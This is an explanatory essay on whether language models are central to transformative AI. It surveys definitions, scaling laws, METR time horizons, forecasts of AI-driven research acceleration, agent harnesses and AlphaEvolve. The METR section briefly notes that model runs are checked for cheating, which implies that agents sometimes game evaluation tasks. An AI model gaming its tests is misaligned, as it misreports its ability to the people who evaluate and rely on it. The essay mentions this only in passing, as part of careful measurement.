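# Are Language Models Central to Transformative AI, or One Part of a Wider Set of Technologies?

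## What the question means

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. Forecasters use "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world as much as farming or industry did. People who expect such a change disagree about how much of it will come from language models. Some think these models, with more and better training, will bring it about largely by themselves. Others think it depends just as much on systems that see, move, simulate the physical world or specialise in a single science, and a few regard language models as a detour. Part of the disagreement comes from people using these terms differently, so this section starts with definitions.

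### How a language model is made

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Gemma 4 31B*, Google's description of its open Gemma 4 models, gives one version a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens and 25.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. From the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. During pretraining, the first and broadest stage, developers run it over a vast body of existing text and score each prediction against the token that really came next:

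loss = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

The penalty is 0.69 if the network gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. A training program then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns grammar, geography and arithmetic, without anyone programming them in, to the extent that they help with prediction. For example, it is hard to predict the last line of a worked sum without doing the sum.

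A model fresh from pretraining continues documents. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common in text. Developers fix this with instruction tuning, in which they collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to predict the answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a problem and a checker scores them. The checker may be a program that runs the model's code, a known solution, or a second model that has learned which replies people prefer. Training then makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The description "it only predicts text" covers the first stage of training and the form of the output, since a finished model still writes one token at a time, but it leaves out what reinforcement learning added.

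Other kinds of system build on language models or compete with them. A multimodal model takes in or produces images, sound or video as well as text. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, so it can choose actions, use tools, see the results and continue towards a goal. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The harness, or scaffold, is the ordinary code around the model that gives it tools, memory and checks. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to a system's own actions, which lets the system try out a move before making it. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements.

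### Which changes count as transformative

Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016). Karnofsky was helping a large charitable funder choose its causes and wanted a name for the most extreme effects that AI might have.

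That definition leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which a system can meet in any of three ways. It could develop another technology that drives such a transition, performing every function of human scientists unaided. It could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, in 2016. Or it could drive the transition itself, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

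A language model would have to do quite different things to qualify by each of these routes. A count of the world's jobs includes a great deal of farming, building and carrying, while a count of wages gives more weight to well-paid office work. The science route seems easier for a system that works only on a computer, but the system must do the work "unaided", so a model that needs people at the laboratory bench does not qualify, however much it speeds them up. Such a model might still meet the rough definition. Karnofsky says that neither definition strictly implies the other.

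The funder, Open Philanthropy, later published a note stressing how much larger this is than what people ordinarily mean by a "transformative technology". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) sorts the looser uses into levels by how broad and how extreme the change is. At every level the change has to be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could muster the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Narrowly transformative AI would alter one domain, as nuclear weapons altered warfare. Plain "transformative" AI would change most important parts of life, as electricity did. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the economy, keeps improving and prompts inventions in the sectors that use it. Radically transformative AI would shift the basic measures of human progress and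 well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

Karnofsky's threshold is the radical level, and electricity falls below it. So a person can believe that language models will matter as much as electricity and still doubt that they will be transformative in Karnofsky's sense. Many people who seem to disagree about language models may only have different thresholds in mind.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a different target. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defined it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, up to the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. AGI in that sense is defined by what a system can do, while transformative AI is defined by its effect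 on the world. Karnofsky's term deliberately allows for AI that is transformative without being AGI. A system that analysed the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and still lack many human abilities. It is less obvious whether AGI could exist without being transformative. Karnofsky expected any fully general system to pass at least the test about jobs and wages, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone allow that some people may doubt whether even human-level AI could match the Industrial Revolution on its own.

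The two targets were already tangled at Davos. Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award who had left Meta to found a company called AMI Labs, said that language models would never reach humanlike intelligence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecast that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, do Nobel-level research in several fields within two, and eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five. Kahn presents these as opposed, and in spirit they are. Yet both could come true, because a machine may take over a great deal of paid work while missing abilities that every person has. (Half of white-collar jobs would also fall short of Karnofsky's test for jobs, which counts all full-time work worldwide.)

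### Three senses of "central"

Calling language models central to a transformation might mean that they cause it, in the sense that it would come much later without them. It might mean that they do most of the work in it, writing the software, planning the experiments and filling the jobs. Or it might mean that the systems in use at the end of it are still language models, with recognisably the same structure and training as today's.

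The answers can differ. Suppose that in 2029 a team of language-model agents devises a new kind of network, which learns from video and from robots' own experience and is never trained to predict text. The agents write its code, run the trials and fix what fails. A few years later the new system is running laboratories and factories, and companies have switched off the older models. If human researchers would have needed another twenty years to find that design, then language models caused the transformation. But they were central only in that causal sense, because they did little of the work in it, and the system that did the work is not a language model. An enthusiast for language models and a critic who had always said that the field needed another design could both say this history proved them right.

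Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) offers some evidence on the causal sense. It reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some components have been automated with humans still involved. This is one company's assessment around one model, and "end-to-end" is a demanding standard, since a large gain in coding may not speed up the whole process if another step is holding it back. Work on language models could also delay the transformation. LeCun complained at Davos that everyone in Silicon Valley is "digging the same trench", and if he is right that a different approach is needed, language models may be drawing money and talent away from it.

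Deciding which systems contribute most is hard when they work together. If a language model directs a robot arm, for example, someone has to decide how much of the result to credit to each.

### Which parts of a current system are a language model?

Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on 13 October 2026, is a good example. Google has since released a more capable model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and is previewing a feature in which agents divide up a project and check one another's work, according to *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026). But Google has shown in detail how Argon runs as an agent with a body. Argon takes in images as well as text, and *Gemini 4 Argon API Pricing & Speed* (ModelIndex, 2026) also lists audio input.

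*Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a simple robot arm has to stand a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin in it. On each turn, Argon receives a picture from a camera on the arm's wrist. Software has drawn a grid of coordinates over the picture, with lines two centimetres apart. Argon writes one sentence about what the picture shows and then a command, such as where to grasp and at what angle. The scaffold carries out the command using a set of ready-made motions, and the next picture shows whether the grasp worked.

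The network that writes the command produces text token by token, and most people would call it a language model. The grid, the loop and the ready-made motions are conventional software. The picture is harder to classify, because Argon has to convert it into a form the network can process alongside words, and a text-only model could not have processed it.

Google's usage does not settle whether that ability is part of the language model or separate from it. In most Gemma 4 models, components called encoders process images and sound, then pass the result to what *Gemma 4 31B* calls "the LLM", which places the encoders outside the language model. The 12B version has no encoders. It feeds patches of an image and raw sound waves almost directly into the network that handles words, so it has no separate part that could be called the LLM. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for a model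 one generation before Argon, likewise describes a single transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) with native support for text, vision and audio.

The name "language model" fits Rao's other demonstrations even less well. In one, Argon controls Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, which has to step on a bin's pedal and drop a can inside. Argon first builds a copy of the bin in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and tries out the moves there. The simulator calculates from equations that people wrote and is not a language model. In another demonstration, Argon spells its own name with five Scrabble tiles inside Gemini Omni, a video model that serves here as a world model. Argon writes timed instructions, Omni generates video of robot hands carrying them out, and Argon inspects the frames and writes the next instructions.

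Omni is harder to classify than the simulator. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes one version as a transformer that accepts text, images, audio and video, and lists its output as video with sound. It belongs to the same family of networks as a language model and follows written instructions, but it doesn't produce text. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini*, shows Gemini, Gemini Omni, Gemini Robotics and an interactive-world generator called Genie as separate lines, so a shared brand name is little help in classifying them.

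The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues openly uses "LLM" loosely, to mean either a language-only system or any large transformer that handles language, code, images or tool commands, depending on the context. Under the narrow definition, Argon is not a language model, and something else is already central. Under the broad definition, Argon is a language model, and Omni and many of the networks that control robots may be too. The claim that language models will be central then becomes very hard to disprove.

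LeCun's remarks at Davos have this problem. Kahn quotes him as ruling out human-level intelligence "by training LLMs or by training on text only", as if those were the same thing, and a defender of Argon can answer that it takes camera images as input. But LeCun's position doesn't depend on the term "LLM". He claims that a system has to learn, from data such as video, to predict the consequences of actions at the level of objects and concepts instead of pixels. Hassabis's position doesn't depend on the term either. He claims that current models cannot learn lastingly from experience after deployment, and that they fall short in learning from few examples, in long-term memory and in planning. Tests can provide evidence about claims like these, whatever the systems are called.

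The least confusing usage is to reserve "language model" for networks whose training began with predicting text, add "multimodal" if they also handle images or sound, and call scaffolds, simulators, video generators and robot controllers by their own names.

### Four positions

Before any of these models existed, Karnofsky asked whether AI would advance through a few broadly applicable approaches or through a very large number of specialised insights, and he considered the question open. The main positions today are partly answers to it.

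Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, come closest to the view that language models are the main driver of transformative AI, and that further progress with such models will be enough to transform research and the economy. Hassabis treats them as a core that needs other parts, with perhaps one or two more breakthroughs needed before AGI. LeCun considers them the wrong foundation and wants to build on world models that learn from the physical world. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone outline a fourth view, in which a cluster of different AI technologies could together bring about the transformation, with no single kind of model at the centre.

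## The case that language models are the main driver

People who make this case think that pushing the method behind today's chatbots further will lead to systems that transform the world, though the chatbots won't do so as they are. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei described such a system, called "powerful AI". It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, has everything a remote worker has (text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, the internet), works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei expected it to resemble today's language models in form, though perhaps with a different architecture or with several models working together. Amodei wrote that biology could use it to make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

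Altman puts more weight on feedback, where researchers use current AI to build better AI. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems design better ones, which then do the same.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, built a detailed scenario around that feedback loop. The scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution, which would meet Karnofsky's threshold. Amodei and Altman run companies that sell language models, so they have a financial interest in the claim. The AI Futures Project has no model to sell and wants the companies to pause. Its agreement therefore counts for more, although much of its evidence comes from inside those companies.

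### Why predicting text might produce general skill

The argument starts with the text people have written. Much of it, including proofs, bug reports, court judgments and disputes, shows reasoning step by step. A network predicts such text better if it can do the reasoning. For example, it can predict the last line of a worked sum more reliably if it can do the sum. Training therefore always favours that ability, though it isn't guaranteed to produce it.

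The evidence that the pressure keeps working began with a curve. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), trained networks of many sizes and found that the average loss fell smoothly as they spent more computing on training:

loss ∝ C^−0.05

Here C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. This improvement is small for so much compute, but it is predictable. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so companies could plan large purchases around them.

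Developers still track loss. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a month after OpenAI published its own. Loss falls over time in both. Developers often express it as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss and is effectively the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of about two. Kaplan says loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds afterwards.

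The curve also does not show which skills will appear at which loss. If scale were the only source of progress, progress would be very expensive. Altman's *Three Observations* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each further gain of the same size multiplies the cost.

### Better methods, as well as bigger computers

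Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. That term covers better network designs, data and training recipes, and anything else that gets the same result from less compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including reinforcement learning, and outsiders' estimates have typically been too high. A reader there pointed out that Anthropic's very largest models may have used more. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 36 units of compute today would take one unit in two years.

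If progress has come mostly from better ideas rather than scale, it depends less on money and electricity and more on the supply of good research, which language models might themselves increase. That would strengthen the case for language models. But enough changes of method could produce a system that nobody would call a language model, which complicates the case. Compute also still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which of their ideas work.

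### Learning from answers that a computer can check

A perfect predictor of human writing would reproduce people's mistakes along with their insights. Reinforcement learning can overcome this because it strengthens whatever works, including methods that appear nowhere in the training text. But it needs reliable scores, which are easiest to get where software can check the results.

Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, found a recent acceleration in capabilities on three metrics that concentrate on programming and mathematics. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark whose set-up has not been a focus of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that it could have missed a change there, because it had only about a year of earlier data for that benchmark. Still, this difference between the metrics is what one would expect if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration.

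The mathematics of 2026 is the best evidence that models can go beyond what people have written. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). They proved that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", giving infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems, about one in eleven of those it was given. The company had given it about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). In November, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

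Mathematicians checked these results in different ways. The Navier–Stokes proof went through a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of an argument written in a formal language. People then need to confirm only that the formal statement matches the intended problem. The Xena Project reported in November 2026 that about 45% of the October manuscripts came with code for such a checker. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified an OpenAI model's argument, produced in May, disproving Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Fable, is extremely quick to check. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), judged that brute force would have been highly unlikely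 to find it, which counts against the idea that these systems succeed only by trying every possibility.

It is less clear how much the models did alone. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up with no outside force. That proof was openly a joint effort of people and AI.

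Mathematics also suits this kind of training unusually well. A proof needs no laboratory and no customers, and it is either right or wrong.

### How long a task can a model finish?

Most paid work is unlike solving open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) concedes that when computers learned to converse, "not much about the world changed". To tell whether models can do jobs, researchers need a measure closer to employment. The best-known one, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person.

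METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. This horizon does not measure how long a model can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

To estimate it, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on its tasks. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then puts the model in a scaffold with tools, runs it six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results. With human time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

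P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If β were 1, the model would reach 80% success only on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

A model that succeeds half the time at a given task length can still succeed or fail consistently on individual tasks. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

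The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), put public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months implies a little over threefold. Earlier in 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* had reported the tenfold pace and predicted that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizeable share of spending on compute. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

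The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timed professionals were unusually fast or slow. The doubling time could also change if METR's stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

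A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also doesn't always make it harder for a machine by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model that could do three-minute tasks was therefore already close to doing half-hour ones, so some of the early growth in horizons required little improvement in ability. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but it is much harder. The growth since early 2025 is in that harder range, so this finding is not a reason to discount it.

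The link between horizons and performance in real jobs is much more disputed. METR warns that its timings show what a newcomer could do without knowing the company or its code, and that its tasks are cleaner than real work. When METR scored results as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, agents did substantially worse. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap using data on how AI performs in research inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

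The 33-fold gap may not last. It is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's pace if models improve as fast on messy work as on clean work. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October. That is only four months, and the kind of work staff gave to agents was also changing. If the slower growth continues, though, time horizons will be of little use for predicting when models can replace researchers.

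### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index does without human timings. It merges many benchmarks into a single score, using a method from educational testing that Ho and colleagues describe. Each AI model has an ability, each benchmark has a difficulty, and the expected score depends on the distance between them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The number a measures how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting these numbers together lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks. It also keeps the scale useful after models have mastered the older benchmarks.

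Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026 on an index that combines AI benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equals roughly four months of progress at that rate. The index is less affected by the quirks of any single test, but it doesn't measure abilities that no benchmark covers, and benchmark designers prefer questions with an answer key.

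### Could language models build what they lack?

The boldest step in the case is that language models could do AI research, since that research is itself computer work. The abilities Hassabis lists as missing, such as lasting learning after deployment, would become research projects for the models. To finish those projects, the models would not need every human ability, only enough skill at AI research to find the next method. Even if their successor worked on different principles, language models would have played a central part in creating it.

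No single figure measures how much of this research they now do, but OpenAI has published some of the most detailed data. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation, counting eight hours as a day. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the ratio as more than three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI counted running time, so a day an agent spends on a dead end adds as much to the total as a day that produces a finding.

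OpenAI also reports that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. Even so, OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under direction, and it is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents were finishing 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without help, but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference software, which runs a finished model.

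Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts a separate study that tried to measure progress directly, rather than activity. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They compared the company's recent scores on its own version of the Epoch index with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025. Scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as that earlier trend, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

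Much of what follows depends on that guess, and outsiders cannot check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The acceleration also falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. In its Argon report, Google said it saw no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research around its own model.

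The AI Futures Project took METR's estimate as its main evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. (The rough calculation is 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9.) In the group's most aggressive forecast three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%. All of the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

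They reached the date by several methods. Extending the recent rise in the models' "research taste", their skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028, and Anthropic's data on how many research tasks it has automated give late 2027. The group's full model, restricted to the runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration today, has a median of February 2027. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because most of these methods extend a recent burst of progress and several rely on figures from one company. But the group no longer relies on time horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon, if any, would amount to a fully automated programmer.

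### Limited compute and weak judgement

The inference could fail if research runs short of something that models can't supply. In AI research, the obvious candidate is compute for experiments. Even a thousand tireless researchers would spend most of their time waiting if they had to share one computer. OpenAI says compute may become a tighter constraint as others ease. It could not say how much of its recent increase in experiments came from AI, because its supply of compute had grown too.

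The same limit applies inside a working day. Suppose that researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half on work that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes coding s times faster, research as a whole becomes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/s)

times faster, which stays below 2 however large s becomes. The argument over Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's growing code output is partly about how strict this limit is, since researchers can change how they work and replace scarce thought with cheap code. Kwa works at METR, where colleagues disagree with the analysis.

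Defenders can answer that METR looked at progress as a whole, with these constraints already in force, and still found an acceleration. The AI Futures Project points out that making progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making researchers 1.7 times as productive. If output grew with the square root of research labour while compute stayed fixed, a 1.7-fold speedup would take nearly three times the labour. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as having observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop a further acceleration. But that describes conditions in October 2026, and a shortage of compute would probably constrain progress later, when AI labour is more plentiful.

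Judgement is the other candidate. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect rapid improvement to continue, but they argue that success where a computer can check the answer is weak evidence about work where nobody can. Mathematics and coding benchmarks, and most of METR's tasks, can be checked this way. The same is true of the work behind METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, which was for well-specified tasks.

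METR has begun testing models on tasks that are hard to score. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's own researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing evaluations is ordinary work for an AI researcher, so the first result directly challenges the expectation of full automation within a year. Kinniment and colleagues also report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, which is the best reply to the objection. If ability on these tasks rises along with ability on easily scored ones but lags behind, the gap would only delay automation. Two tests can't settle whether that is happening, and the first shows no trend to extrapolate because none of the designs was judged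 useful.

AI research lies somewhere between the two kinds of work, which helps the case for automating it. A computer can check whether a new training method lowers the loss, but the check may take weeks on thousands of chips, so somebody has to choose which few ideas to test. When compute is limited, a laboratory's speed depends on its taste in choosing ideas, and the evidence for language models is weakest on this skill. The difficulty is greater if software experiments cannot supply a missing ability. If the next method has to learn from years of robots handling real objects, for example, an automated researcher could design it in an afternoon but would still have to wait for the data.

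## The case that language models are a core that needs other parts

Demis Hassabis, like Amodei and Altman, now expects AGI within a few years and expects language models to be part of it, but unlike them he thinks the models still lack something important. At Davos in January 2026, he spoke of one or two missing breakthroughs and, Kahn reported, gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's. Besides the gaps in learning, memory and planning, he named a gap in creativity. He said AI had begun to settle conjectures people had posed, but would also have to come up with important conjectures itself, which he called much harder.

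Hassabis was running Google DeepMind at the time. In August he handed its daily management to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the change to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, where Hassabis added that AGI felt "close at hand".

At Davos, Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away. He shortened that to three to five years by June and two to three by October, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In June he also predicted ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, far above Karnofsky's threshold.

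Hassabis still seems to think the missing parts are needed. In June he said that long contexts don't produce long-term intelligence, and that agents also need to store memories, consolidate them and avoid forgetting, according to 新浪网's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026). In October, 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind still had several technical limits to overcome. His shorter forecast therefore presumably means that he expects the breakthroughs to come sooner. The Chinese report links the change partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also leads. But Isomorphic's main system is specialised for biology, so its progress is weak evidence that general models are about to gain memory or creativity.

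Hassabis has proposed a test for creativity, at least. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes his "Einstein Test", which would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A pass would be strong evidence of creativity, but a failure would be harder to interpret because the surviving text from before 1911 is a small fraction of the amount today's models learn from.

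Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the Gemini models at Google DeepMind, gave a similar view in May 2026 on the Unsupervised Learning podcast, in the episode *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*. He thinks that many people would have called today's models AGI seven years earlier, but that the models still can't learn continually from real experience. He also thinks a company can pursue both self-improving AI and world models. AI can do the research, which he is working on himself, but the research has to improve some particular model. He wants that model to draw on images and video, because language models have already absorbed most of what people have written down.

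### How an agent does a job

Suppose an online shop overcharges some customers by a penny when they combine two discounts, and a developer asks an agent to fix the bug. The harness, the code around the model, assembles a prompt containing the request, a list of tools and any notes saved from earlier jobs. The model reads this and writes a command to search the shop's code for the word "discount". The model can't run the command itself, so the harness has to recognise it, run the search, add the results to the prompt and call the model again.

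On the next pass, the model finds that the code rounds the price after each discount. It outputs an edit that rounds only once, at the end, and a command for the harness to run the shop's automatic tests, which serve as the checker. One test fails because a monthly sales report relied on the old rounding. The harness adds the error message to the prompt, the model corrects the report, and every test passes. Before finishing, the model adds a line to a notes file saying that the report and the checkout share a rounding function. Language models keep no memory between jobs, which is why van Duijn and colleagues call them "memory-less functions", but the harness can put that line in the model's prompt for a job next month.

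If the same mistake also affects the phone app and the accounting software, the harness may start three agents, each with its own copy of the code, and a fourth to merge their changes. Often all four are the same model with different instructions. The coordinating software controls which files each agent may edit, passes messages between them and tests the merged result. Dividing the work saves time and keeps each prompt short, but it doesn't give the agents any knowledge the model lacked.

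Checkers matter more as jobs get longer. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the job, its chance of finishing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Now add a checker that catches nine mistakes in ten and lets the model try the step once more. The chance of failure at each step falls from 1% to about 0.11%, and the chance of finishing rises to about 90%, with no improvement in the model. (This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the checker never rejects good work. Real agents often repeat a mistake, so they gain less.)

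### AlphaEvolve: what each part contributed

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, builds this kind of checking into a search (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the results. Software then picks an earlier program from a database and shows it to a Gemini model, along with other successful attempts and their scores. The model proposes an edit, and the scoring function runs the edited program. Promising programs go into the database for use in later prompts. The database keeps a variety of programs so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea.

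AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49, and nobody had improved on that for complex matrices in 56 years. The gain is small. When a program applies the new method repeatedly to multiply large n×n matrices, the number of operations grows as n^2.79 instead of n^2.81. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

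To see what each part contributed, Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and reran it on two mathematical problems. In one version, the model received the same starting program every time, so it could not build on earlier successes. In another, they used only a small language model. Both versions did worse than the full system, so both the search and the stronger model contributed to its results. A comparison with FunSearch, Google DeepMind's similar system from 2023, suggests that a better model reduces the amount of search needed. FunSearch used weaker models and needed millions of proposals to improve short functions, while AlphaEvolve needed thousands and could edit whole files. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the model may not explain the whole difference.

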